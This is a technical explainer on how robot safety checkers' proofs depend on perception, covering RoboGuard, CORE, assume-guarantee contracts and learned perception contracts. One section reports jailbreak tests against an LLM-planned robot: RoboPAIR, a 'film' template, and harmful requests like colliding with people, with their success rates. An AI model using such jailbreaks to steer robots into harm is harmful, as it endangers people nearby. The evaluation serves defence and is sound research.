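# Perception contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning for robot safety checkers

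## What does a robot safety checker's proof assume about perception?

A robot safety checker is software that tests a robot's proposed plan or action against explicit safety rules, then accepts, rejects or replaces it. These checkers matter more now that large language models plan for robots, because a language model can plan a route that does not exist or follow a malicious user's instructions. If the rules are written in a formal logic, a mathematical proof can show that the checker never allows a plan that breaks them. But the proof is about a description of the robot's surroundings, which the robot itself produces from cameras and laser scanners. If that description is wrong, the robot can hit someone even when its plan satisfies every rule.

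A few terms keep the description apart from the thing described. *Ground truth* is the actual state of the robot and its surroundings: where the walls are, whether somebody is standing in the corridor. The *perceived state* is the estimate of the ground truth that perception passes to the planner, the controller or the checker. A *world model* is the stored perceived state over which a plan checker reasons, for example a graph of regions and objects. (The phrase has another current sense, a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, and that is how *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses it.)

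### One command, from the sensors to the wheels

*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose handling of a command we can trace from start to finish. The robot is a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research vehicle with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a camera that records depth and colour. In one outdoor mission, the user writes that recent construction may have disrupted supplies by sea and asks the robot to check.

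The lidar readings go to two programs, one that estimates how the robot has moved and one that picks out ground it can drive on. The mapper builds a graph from their output. Its region nodes are points where the robot can stand, and an edge between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other. Camera images go to GroundingDINO, a neural network that detects objects named in a list of words. A tracker merges repeated sightings into single objects with coordinates, and the mapper ties each object to a region from which the robot can see it. The detector and tracker run about five times a second.

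The graph then goes as text to a planner that runs on the language model GPT-4. The planner has to infer that supplies arriving by sea would be at the dock, and it answers with function calls such as `goto(dock)`. A validation step, itself a simple safety checker, rejects any call to drive to a region that the graph does not connect to the robot's position. Calls that pass go to a standard navigation program, which turns them into motion. The planner works only from the graph's entries for the dock and the road, which may not match the real places. In this mission, the initial map was out of date and lacked a newly built fence, which the robot discovered only on the way.

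### Safety properties, invariants and a formula

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026), a checker for a simulated four-legged robot, uses the exact definition, in which every run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The robot never enters the room" is a safety property, but "the robot eventually reaches the dock" is not, because after any finite time the robot may still get there.

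SafeTap and several other checkers for robots driven by language models write such requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of steps. Its smallest parts are statements that are true or false at a single step, such as `goto(ground_21)`, "the robot is going to region ground_21". Ordinary connectives join them (`!` for not, `&` for and, `->` for implies), and temporal operators place them in time: `G` for always, `F` for eventually, `X` for at the next step, `U` for until. So

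`G(!goto(ground_21))`

means that at no step does the robot go to ground_21. A plan that goes to the hall, then to ground_21, then to the dock breaks the formula at its second step, whatever comes after.

To prove that a system keeps a safety property for ever, engineers usually look for an *invariant*: a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and implies safety. For a moving robot it might be that the nearest obstacle is always farther away than the robot's stopping distance. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, write the continuous-time form as

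x(0) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0,

where x(t) is the robot's state at time t and S is the set of safe states. If the robot starts in S, it stays in S.

A checker can only evaluate x and S as perception provides them. In the SPINE trials, the lidar did not detect anything closer than about one metre. When the robot came closer than that to an obstacle, the obstacle disappeared from the map, the robot tried to drive through it, and a person had to take over. A checker using that map would have found the stopping-distance condition satisfied when it was actually violated.

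### RoboGuard

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025, accepted by a journal in February 2026), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues put a more ambitious checker, RoboGuard, on top of the SPINE planner. The designer supplies a description of the functions the robot can call and general rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

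While the robot runs, a second language model, the "root-of-trust" model, receives these rules and the current graph. It never receives the user's prompt, so a user cannot manipulate it directly. It works through the rules one at a time and writes LTL constraints, each with a reason. In one published example, the graph places two people at the region ground_21, and the model writes `G(!goto(ground_21))` with the reason "There is a person on ground_21". For a doorway, it writes `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`, which allows the robot to go there but requires it to leave eventually. The conjunction of all the constraints is the safety specification, φ_safe.

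The second stage, which uses no language model, turns the proposed plan into a "word", a sequence with one symbol per action, and compiles φ_safe into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. For the ground_21 constraint alone, two states are enough. The automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there until it reads `goto(ground_21)`, which sends it to a rejecting state it cannot leave. If the automaton is in an accepting state at the end of the word, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the module returns φ_safe instead.

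Theorem III.2 of the paper covers this second stage. The module's output is safe "as determined by the safety specifications" φ_safe, whatever plan p the planner proposes. Ravichandran and colleagues note that safety therefore depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer means by safety in that setting.

RoboGuard was tested against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its own refusals. The planner and the root-of-trust model both ran on GPT-4o. The test used seven kinds of harmful request, such as colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit or finding a place to detonate a bomb. Each was worded ten ways, making 70 prompts, and each prompt ran in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to write a jailbreak and revise it over several rounds.

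| Attack in simulation | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a "this is only a film" template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees RoboGuard's verdicts | not measured | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker also sees the graph and the constraints | not measured | 5.2% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from over 92% to under 3%, is for the prepared attack. An attacker with full access did somewhat better, at 5.2%, which is still low. All the harmless test tasks succeeded with and without RoboGuard. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate on 35 harmful prompts from 100% to 0%.

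This is strong evidence about jailbreaks. Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the first stage, where the model sometimes missed a constraint, for instance by not identifying a hammer as a possible weapon. Their ablation is consistent with this explanation, since attack success in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when they stopped the root-of-trust model from reasoning step by step.

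### Where the graph and the room part ways

Theorem III.2 does not require the graph to match the room. RoboGuard builds its formulas from atomic statements, each of which is a possible robot action on a node of the current world model, so a person without a node cannot appear in any formula. Suppose the detector misses both people in the ground_21 example, while the rules and the plan stay the same. Nothing in the graph would then lead the root-of-trust model to write `G(!goto(ground_21))`, so the automaton accepts the plan and the robot drives towards two people it has not detected. The theorem still holds, because the plan satisfies φ_safe.

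The simulated trials could not have exposed such an error. Ravichandran and colleagues took maps that the robot's mapper had built, randomly added and removed regions and objects, and gave RoboGuard the resulting graph as text. This graph was the whole simulated environment, so the perceived state matched the ground truth by construction.

The hardware trials used real perception, and one shows how RoboGuard depends on it. The user's prompt told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The graph contained no person at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapper added a person, RoboGuard wrote the constraint and blocked the approach, as intended. Until the mapper detected the person, RoboGuard gave them no protection. The trials measured how often attacks succeeded, not how often the mapper missed a person or put one in the wrong region.

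The RoboGuard paper states in its limitations section that the system "requires an accurate world model", that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures, and that the remedy "requires perception safeguards". It doesn't specify those safeguards. The word "severely" seems to understate the risk, since one missing node in the world model is enough to cause a safety failure.

Some of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later with CORE, the system behind the invariance formula above. CORE uses a vision-language model to infer safety rules from camera images, marks safe and unsafe ground on a map, and adjusts the robot's velocity to keep it on safe ground. Its proof explicitly assumes that while the robot is in the safe set, a map update never reclassifies the spot where it stands as unsafe. Perception therefore has to find each dangerous region before the robot enters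 it. If the map is updated too late, the invariant can fail even though every motion command was correct.

On a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE behaved correctly in 26 of 30 runs. One of the four failures came from an over-cautious rule, and the others came from rules attached to the wrong place and from misdetected objects. None came from enforcement, the part with the classical proof. Thirty runs are few, but the pattern is consistent with enforcement being sound and perception being the weak point. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a probabilistic guarantee that the robot will traverse 90% of trajectories safely. This guarantee depends on a correctly calibrated detection rate.

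Other checkers also rely on correct perception. Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that their quadruped follows its rules whatever the language model commands. One rule limits speed to level 3 on slippery terrain. In simulation, operators' commands led to 495 violations without the checker and none with it. The checker got the terrain type from the simulator, but on a real robot it would have to come from a sensor. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise among the problems of moving to hardware and perception uncertainty as a next step.

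### Three conditions

A checker's proof applies to a real robot only if the rule was translated correctly, the perceived state was adequate, and the robot executed the plan as modelled. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) are unusually open about these assumptions in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. Their LTL checker achieved a 100% safety rate in a household simulator and on a Spot robot, once experts had verified the formulas. For the robot trials, they assume no mistranslation in those formulas and no mechanical failure. Their claim to detect violations in advance assumes "perfect truth value functions and transition model". A truth value function determines whether a statement such as "the fridge is open" holds at a given step. In the simulated trials, they took these values from the simulator.

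People can and should check the translation by reading it. In the RoboGuard example with the two people, one constraint forbids going to `construction_1`, while another constraint and the planner's reasoning refer to `construction_area_1`. If both names mean the same place, the first constraint forbids a move that no plan would contain. The mismatch did no harm in this example because the other constraint covered the area.

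Execution can depart from the model even when the robot's hardware works. SPINE's `goto` searches the graph for the shortest route, and its planner is instructed to name only the final destination. RoboGuard's atomic statements also name the destination. Under the published definitions, a plan to `goto(ground_10)` therefore satisfies `G(!goto(ground_7))` even if the shortest route to ground_10 runs through ground_7. Whether the robot avoids ground_7 depends on the navigation software, which the proof does not cover.

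The condition on perception is harder to check than either of these, because it compares the perceived state with the ground truth, and a running robot has only the perceived state. It is also harder to state, because accuracy is too strict a requirement in some ways and too weak in others. Listing a stool as a chair in the graph is probably harmless, but an error about one person may be fatal even if the graph is right about everything else in the building. The proof requires that the graph's errors not matter to the rules in force. A perception contract is an attempt to express this requirement as a relation between ground truth and perceived state that allows only errors under which the system still preserves its invariant.

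## How does assume-guarantee reasoning make perception error part of the proof?

Engineers often have to prove something about a component whose surroundings they do not control. They usually write an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G), and prove that the component ensures the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. A robot controller's surroundings include perception, so an engineer can write the largest error that perception may make into A. The proof then holds for a robot with imperfect perception, as long as the error stays within that bound.

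### How contracts combine

Assume-guarantee reasoning comes from proofs about ordinary programs, which link a precondition (what must hold when the program starts) to a postcondition (what then holds when it ends). These two conditions are not enough for programs that run in parallel, because one can interfere with another halfway through. Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) uses a pair of assertions to specify each process in a network where processes communicate only by messages. Stark's *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (1986) explains that if the assumption in such a pair has held at every earlier point of a run, the guarantee holds up to and including the present point. Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) covers programs that can also interfere through shared storage. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone's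 *Un modele générique de contrat* (2007) later gave a general model of contracts for embedded systems, the computers inside machines.

Two operations on contracts matter here, and Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give their current definitions. One is *refinement*. A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

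(A′ ⟹ A) ∧ ((G ∨ ¬A) ⟹ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)).

Suppose a robot's safety proof relies on a contract that its distance estimator overstates distances by at most 0.4 m in daylight. An estimator that stays within 0.3 m of the true distance by day and by night refines that contract, so engineers can swap it in without redoing the rest of the proof.

The other operation, *composition*, gives the contract of two connected components. Its guarantee is that both components keep their contracts, and its assumption is

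(A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′).

The last two cases arise only when a component's assumptions hold but its guarantee fails. If both components work as specified, the formula reduces to A ∧ A′. Each component may guarantee some of what the other assumes, and whatever neither guarantees remains an assumption about the outside world.

Composing contracts can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. In an emergency-braking example by Narter and colleagues, a supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and commands a speed, which the vehicle follows to within 0.5 m/s. The supervisor commands a stop when d is 10 m or less and slows the vehicle between 10 and 15 m. Just beyond 15 m, it may command any speed between d/10 and d/5, so at 16 m it may command 1.6 m/s. But the vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s. When the software computes the composition,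 it adds the assumption, found in neither contract, that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever there is no warning.

In this example d is the *measured* distance, and the contracts do not account for any difference between it and the true distance. Contracts alone therefore do not solve the problem that RoboGuard's theorem left open. Solving it requires adding perception as a component, with a contract that relates the measured distance to the true one.

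### Why the circular argument works

Perception also relies on assumptions, some of which depend on how the robot moves. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) studies a farm robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. A neural network estimates the robot's position and heading from camera images. If the robot turns more than 30 degrees away from the row, the camera faces the crops and the network fails, so the paper counts turning that far as unsafe, just like hitting the corn.

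The controller keeps the camera pointing along the row as long as the estimates are good, and the estimates are good as long as the camera points along the row. This looks circular because each component's guarantee depends on the other's.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, examine the problem with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. We can drop both assumptions and conclude that c and d always stay at 0. Otherwise, one process would have to change its variable first, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held.

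The conclusion depends on the type of property. Suppose the first process guarantees that c *eventually* equals 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees the reverse. The same copying processes satisfy these contracts, yet both variables stay at 0 forever. "Eventually" is not a safety property, and there is no first moment at which a process breaks it. A robot can get stuck in the same way if the mapper can identify an object only once the robot moves closer, and the planner moves closer only once the mapper has identified the object. Both components satisfy their contracts while the robot stands still. Stark's proof rule covers such properties, but it requires at least one link in every circle of dependence to hold for a reason outside that circle.

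For safety properties, Abadi and Lamport make the argument exact by adding a time step to the contract, so that if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. A plain implication, "if A always holds, G always holds", would be too weak. If two processes each assumed the other's guarantee and both broke their own at once, both assumptions would be false and both implications would still be true. The extra step excludes no components in practice, because a component that satisfied the plain implication but not the stronger contract would have to predict that its environment was about to fail or react to it instantly.

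Someone places the farm robot in the row, facing along it. The first view is good, so the first estimate is good. The controller acts on that estimate and moves the robot to a position that gives another good view, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Each estimate depends on the robot's position at the same step, but each position depends only on estimates from earlier steps, and this delay in the loop is enough for a proof by induction.

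This induction carries the invariant from each step to the next, so the invariant is called *inductive*. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) shows that engineers can find a smaller invariant for each component under that component's contract, and that the conjunction of these invariants is an invariant of the whole system.

### A robot and a stationary person

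A robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a stationary person and can brake at 1.5 m/s². Every 0.2 seconds, a checker either lets the robot continue until the next check or makes it brake to a stop. How far away must the person be for the checker to let the robot continue?

The robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m before the next check. If the checker then refuses, the robot needs v²/2a = 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m to stop from full speed. The robot can therefore drive on only if the true distance to the person is at least 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m. This condition preserves the invariant that the distance to the person is never less than the robot's stopping distance, because at least 0.75 m remains at the next check.

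But the checker only has the perceived distance. Suppose perception overstates distances by at most 0.4 m. A perceived distance of 1.05 m might then be a true distance of 0.65 m, and the robot would hit the person. The checker has to demand a perceived distance of 1.05 + 0.40 = 1.45 m. With d for the true distance and d̂ for the perceived one, the assumption is

d̂ ≤ d + 0.4,

so d̂ ≥ 1.45 implies d ≥ 1.05, and the rest of the argument goes through as before. Perception error is now part of the proof. The assumption has no lower limit because a robot that underestimates the distance merely brakes too early.

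The margin makes the robot more cautious. If its perception is exact, it stops between 0.40 and 0.70 m from the person, whereas without the margin it would have stopped within 0.30 m. It also does not start when someone is 1.4 m away, although it could safely do so. A better distance estimator would let the designer reduce the margin.

Missing a person is a different kind of error from misjudging their distance. If the detector finds nobody, there is no d̂ to compare with d, and the checker lets the robot continue because the perceived state contains no obstacle. Measurements of distance error can easily hide this failure, since they cover only the people the detector found. A detector could be accurate to 5 cm on every person it reports and still fail to report one in ten. The contract therefore needs a separate clause requiring that whenever a person stands in the robot's path less than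 1.05 m ahead, the perceived state contains an obstacle there, at a perceived distance below 1.45 m. This clause doesn't require perception to recognise the obstacle as a person. It also allows perception to report obstacles that don't exist, although frequent false reports would make the robot stop too often to be useful.

The existence clause also has to hold after the robot has stopped. If our robot had a lidar like SPINE's, which misses anything closer than about a metre, and no other record of the person, it would brake correctly and stop half a metre away. The person would then disappear from its map, and the checker would permit it to start again. To prevent this, the robot would need either another sensor that detects obstacles within that metre or a map that keeps them in memory.

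### The theorem on perception contracts

Astorga and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They start with a system that engineers have already proved safe assuming perfect perception, then ask for which perception errors the proof still holds.

The theory has a controller, an environment and a set of *percepts*, which are the quantities the controller needs to know, such as the distance to the person. The percepts' true values are p, and their estimates are p̂. A sensor turns the state of the environment into an "impression", such as a camera image, and the neural network turns the impression into p̂. The environment also has *latent* variables, such as the wetness of the floor, which affect what happens but are not among the percepts. A configuration c of the system records whether it is the controller's or the environment's turn to move, the true percepts, the controller's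 latest command, the latent variables and the controller's internal state.

Let Inv be an inductive invariant that proves the system safe under perfect perception. At a configuration c that satisfies Inv, an estimate p̂ *preserves the invariant* if every configuration that the controller can produce by acting on p̂ also satisfies Inv. Preserve_Inv(c) is the set of all such estimates. It always contains the true value, because Inv is inductive under perfect perception, and it usually contains many other estimates too.

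A *perception contract* is then a predicate PC(p, p̂) such that whenever it holds, p̂ belongs to Preserve_Inv(c) for every configuration c that satisfies Inv and has the true percepts p. As a single formula:

PC(p, p̂) ∧ Inv(p, fb, l, s) ∧ T(s, p̂, s′, fb′) ⟹ Inv(p, fb′, l, s′).

Here fb is the command, l is the latent variables, s is the controller's internal state, T is the controller's transition relation, and primes mark new values. For brevity, the formula omits the record of whose turn it is. T uses the estimate p̂, but Inv uses the true value p both before and after the controller's move. This matches the situation of a real robot, which acts on its perceived state but has to be safe in its actual state.

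The condition must hold "for every configuration" because a contract refers only to percepts. If the floor might be dry or wet and the percepts don't show which, any estimate the contract permits has to be harmless on both.

Theorem 3.1 states that the system is safe in the real environment, with its real sensor and neural network, if four premises hold:

- The environment model simulates the real environment. Each real initial state has a counterpart in the model with the same percepts, and the model can match every move that the real environment makes.
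- Inv is an invariant of the controller and the model under perfect perception, and it implies safety.
- PC is a perception contract with respect to Inv.
- In every configuration that the real system can reach, the true percepts and the network's estimate satisfy PC.

The proof is an induction on the number of steps. At the start, the real environment has a counterpart in the model, and Inv holds there. Suppose Inv holds after some number of steps. The network produces an estimate that satisfies PC, so by the definition of a contract the controller's response preserves Inv. The model can match the environment's next move, and Inv is inductive for the model, so Inv holds again. Since Inv implies safety, the system is safe at every step.

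Inv must be inductive, not merely true of every state that the system reaches under perfect perception. A robot that acts on wrong estimates will reach other states. For example, it may drift to one side of the corridor, or come closer to the person before it brakes. The proof must also cover what happens from those states, so Inv must be preserved from every state that satisfies it, including states that only a perception error could cause.

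The premise about PC covers only reachable configurations. Nobody has to show that the farm robot's network works when the camera faces the corn, because the induction shows that the robot never turns that far. This is the same circular argument as before, and the induction resolves the circularity in the same way.

The theorem's mathematics is simple. Two of its premises, that Inv is an invariant and that PC is a contract, concern only formulas, so engineers can establish them with existing verification tools. The other two concern the physical world. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove that a network satisfies its contract, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which ground truth, so they rely on tests.

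The paper pays less attention to the premise about the environment model, but this premise can fail just as badly. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.0 m/s². It then needs 1.125 m to stop, so the checker should let it continue only if the true distance is at least 1.425 m. If the checker lets it continue at 1.05 m, as the dry-floor proof allows, the robot will hit the person even if perception is exact. The same can happen if the person is moving. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 0.2 m before the next check and another metre while the robot brakes, which raises the required distance from 1.05 to 2.25 m.

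### Conformance and correctness

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) write a perception contract as a map instead of a predicate. The map M assigns each true state x a set M(x) of permitted observations. The two forms are equivalent when the observations are percepts, and M(p) is then the set of estimates p̂ for which PC(p, p̂) holds. The map makes it easier to separate the two things that have to be shown.

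In their notation, the perception module h produces the observation h(x, e) from the state x and the environmental conditions e, such as fog or low light. The controller g turns the observation into a command, and the dynamics f give the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))).

R is a set of safe states that the system would never leave if perception and control were perfect. The map M is a perception contract if it satisfies two conditions:

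- *Conformance*: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for all x in R and all e in a stated set of conditions E′.
- *Correctness*: f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for all x in R.

(The paper prints ⊆ in the conformance condition, but h returns a single observation, and the paper's proof uses ∈.) Conformance means the real perception module makes only errors that the contract allows, and correctness means no error the contract allows can take the system out of R. If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays there, because the observation is in M(x) by conformance and the next state is therefore in R by correctness.

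For the braking robot at full speed, M(d) contains every perceived distance up to d + 0.4, and it contains the observation "nobody there" only if d is at least 1.05 m. Correctness is the calculation in the section before last, which uses only a speed, a deceleration and a threshold and can be checked by hand. Conformance concerns the camera and the neural network, so people can test it without knowing anything about brakes. This separation is a large part of the appeal of perception contracts, because verification tools for control systems are mature but cannot handle images, while a test set of images can show how large a network's errors are but not whether they matter.

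Enlarging M(x) makes it easier for a detector to conform to the contract but harder for the contract to be correct. If M(x) contains only the exactly correct observation, the contract is correct as long as the controller is safe under perfect perception, but no real detector conforms to it. Every detector conforms if M(x) contains all possible observations, but the contract is then incorrect because it lets the detector report an empty corridor when someone is standing in it. A useful contract lies between these extremes, and for some combinations of detector and controller none exists. In that case, the designer has to improve the detector, make the controller more cautious (as the 1.45 m threshold does) or prove safety with a different invariant.

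Conformance also depends on the conditions E′. Miao and colleagues simulate a car that follows another vehicle using an object detector and a lane-detection network. In one bad-weather scene, the detector does not find the vehicle ahead. A module that conforms in clear daylight may not conform in fog, so a claim of conformance must include the conditions under which it holds. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, meaning the places, weather, light and speeds for which they designed the system.

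A robot in operation cannot check conformance because it has the observation but not the true state x. Miao and colleagues therefore use the *preimage* of M, written M⁻¹, which maps an observation to the set of true states that could have produced it.

### How much error, and where

Engineers often describe a sensor by a single error bound, such as ±0.4 m. A perception contract can be more permissive, because the error a system can tolerate usually depends on its state. Astorga and colleagues define Γ as the set of all pairs (p, p̂) in which the estimate is harmless in every configuration that satisfies the invariant. Every perception contract describes some subset of Γ. For the braking robot at full speed, with the threshold at 1.45 m, Γ is exactly the set of pairs (d, d̂) with d ≥ 1.05 or d̂ < 1.45.

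| True distance at a check | Harmless perceived distances | Overestimate the robot can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | below 1.45 m | just under 0.70 m |
| 0.90 m | below 1.45 m | just under 0.55 m |
| 1.04 m | below 1.45 m | just under 0.41 m |
| 1.05 m or more | any | unlimited |

The robot is most sensitive to error just below 1.05 m, where a small overestimate is enough to make the checker permit motion it should refuse. Beyond 1.05 m, perception can be wrong by any amount, because the robot can safely drive on until the next check regardless of its distance estimate. The rule d̂ ≤ d + 0.4 is a valid contract but stricter than safety requires. For example, a detector that placed a person at 10 m instead of 5 m would violate it without endangering anyone.

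For most systems Γ is much more complicated, and a simple logic may not be able to express it. Astorga and colleagues therefore look for simpler contracts inside Γ, learning them from images with known ground truth.

Their main example is a simulated electric car that has to stay in a lane 4 m wide. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and from these the software estimates the car's distance d from the centre line and its heading error ψ, the angle between the car and the lane. At speed v, the controller steers by the angle ψ + arctan(0.45 d/v), up to a limit of 0.61 radians. They measure how far the car is from ideal driving by V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians.

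One natural invariant is that V never increases from one step to the next, so the car never moves farther from the centre line. Astorga and colleagues use this invariant to prove the car safe under perfect perception. With real perception, it fails near the centre line, where the car is in the least danger. Suppose the car is 2 cm to the right of the line, travelling parallel to it at 2.8 m/s, and perception places it 2 cm to the left. The controller steers slightly to the right. By the published equations, after one step of 0.05 seconds the car is about half a millimetre farther from the line, so V has increased and the invariant no longer holds.

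Making LaneNet more accurate wouldn't solve this, because even a small error can make it estimate the car to be on the wrong side of the centre line when the car is close enough to that line. No real detector could therefore conform to a contract for this invariant, even though the car is in no danger of leaving its lane.

The solution is to relax the invariant. Astorga and colleagues replace "V never increases" with

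V(next) ≤ max(V(now), ρ),

where ρ is a threshold. With ρ = 1, the car may wander as it likes while V is below 1, but once V is above 1 it must not increase. The relaxed condition still keeps the car in its lane. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre line with a heading error of at most 15 degrees, which makes V at most 1.23. V can never rise above that value, so the car never gets more than 1.23 m from the centre line, and the lane boundary is 2 m away.

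The published equations also show that the tolerated error depends strongly on position. At 2.8 m/s, the car can move sideways by at most 0.14 m and turn by less than 0.05 radians in one step, so V changes by less than 0.15. If V is 0.85 or less, no estimate can take it above 1 in a single step, so the contract can allow any estimate in the middle of the lane. But the condition applies again at the next step, and if the errors persist, the car soon reaches positions where the contract allows less error.

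At 1.2 m from the centre line, however, a car driving parallel to the lane must not steer outwards at all. When perception has the distance right, this requirement allows a heading error of about 11 degrees in the dangerous direction. A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be strict enough for the edge, and LaneNet would then violate it in the middle of the lane, where the error does no harm.

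Astorga and colleagues tested the effect of relaxing the invariant on 24,144 simulated camera images, which they divided into 40 regions by distance from the centre line and heading. They counted a region as safe if acting on LaneNet's estimate preserved the invariant for every image in it. With the strict invariant, 22 regions were safe. With ρ = 1 and the same images, network and controller, 30 were safe. The additional eight had counted as unsafe only because the strict invariant was stronger than safety required.

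In all ten remaining unsafe regions, the car is far from the centre line or has a large heading error. When the car is at the edge of the road and its camera points away from the lane, LaneNet often fails, and the controller steers the car off the road. A weaker invariant cannot help there, because any condition that allowed those errors would no longer imply that the car stays in its lane.

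## How are perception contracts built from data, and how well do they hold?

The braking robot's contract, d̂ ≤ d + 0.4, is short enough to work out by hand. A contract for the lane-keeping car is much harder to write, because LaneNet makes different errors in different parts of the lane and nobody can predict them by inspecting the network. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write one even after studying the network's errors on hundreds or thousands of images. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and his collaborators have therefore published four methods that build contracts automatically.

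All four methods start from images with known ground truth. They run the network on each image and pair its estimate of the percepts with the true values. The methods differ mainly in what they give up when no correct contract allows all the errors in these pairs.

### Error sets sized by the controller

Hsieh, Li and colleagues introduced the earliest method in 2022, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They replaced the camera and network with a map M that, like a perception contract, gives a set of estimates for each true state. They call the map an *abstraction* of perception if the network always conforms to it. Their own abstractions are "approximate" because nobody has shown that the network always conforms to them.

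The method divides the possible states into cells. In each cell i, linear regression on the labelled pairs finds the network's average estimate as a function A_i z* + b_i of the true percepts z*. This captures systematic bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left. The method then draws a ball around the average:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A_i z* + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i }.

The controller determines the radius r_i. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches over every state in the cell for the smallest distance between the ball's centre and an estimate that would make the controller break the invariant. The method sets r_i just below that distance, or to infinity if no such estimate exists.

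Suppose the braking robot's detector overstates distances by 0.10 m on average. In the cell of true distances from 0.85 to 0.95 m, an estimate of 1.45 m or more is dangerous. For a person at 0.95 m, the centre of the ball is 1.05 m, 0.40 m short of the smallest dangerous estimate. For a person at 0.85 m, the gap is 0.50 m. The whole cell shares one radius, so the smaller gap limits it to just under 0.40 m.

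Each set is correct by construction because it stops before the first dangerous estimate. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the sets into C code for the controller and the car, and verified the result with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs. This check matters because code can differ from the equations it implements.

Conformance is then something to measure. Hsieh and colleagues ran the network on fresh images and recorded the fraction p̂ of estimates that fell inside the sets, which they call *precision*. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sampling, the true precision p under the same sampling satisfies

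p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of test images. They used at least 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, which makes the last term 0.062. A cell with a measured precision of 0.98 therefore has a true precision of at least 0.918, with 90% confidence. The confidence applies to one cell at a time. Across a grid of 40 cells, as many as four such bounds could be wrong on average.

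The lane-keeping car experiments used grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells. On the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%. Smaller cells help because regression fits them better and because each cell's most sensitive state limits the radius for fewer other states. Precision was close to zero around the centre line until the invariant was relaxed, and it stayed low where the car was far from the line and pointing away from it. A crop-following robot, tested in simulated fields of corn and tobacco, showed almost the same pattern.

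Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the car stays safe, because the test images may not resemble conditions on the road. Precision can also understate safety, because a ball extends equally in all directions. In the braking example, an estimate of 0.5 m for a person at 0.9 m falls outside the ball, but that error would only make the robot brake early.

### Learning from counterexamples

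Perceptor, the program that Astorga and colleagues wrote to learn contracts, uses logical formulas instead of balls. It works region by region:

1. Perceptor labels a training pair positive if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant, and negative if it doesn't.
2. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a nested set of if-then tests, that accepts all the positive pairs and rejects all the negative pairs collected so far. Each test compares a sum or difference of true and estimated values with a constant.
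3. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that lets the controller break the invariant.
4. If Gurobi finds such a pair, Perceptor adds it to the negative pairs and builds a new tree. If it finds none, the tree is the contract.

The images determine which errors the contract must allow, while the solver finds errors it must forbid, including ones that appear in no image.

One of the published contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and heading back towards it at an angle of 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees). It becomes readable after a change of variables. Let y be the true distance from the line and φ the true angle towards it, with ŷ and φ̂ for the estimates. Let a = y − ŷ be the amount by which perception underestimates the distance, and b = φ̂ − φ the amount by which it overestimates the angle. The contract then has three cases:

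- If a + b is below 0.163, it accepts the estimate as long as b is below 0.132.
- If a + b is at least 0.163 but below 0.415, it accepts the estimate only if y − φ − φ̂ is at least 0.859.
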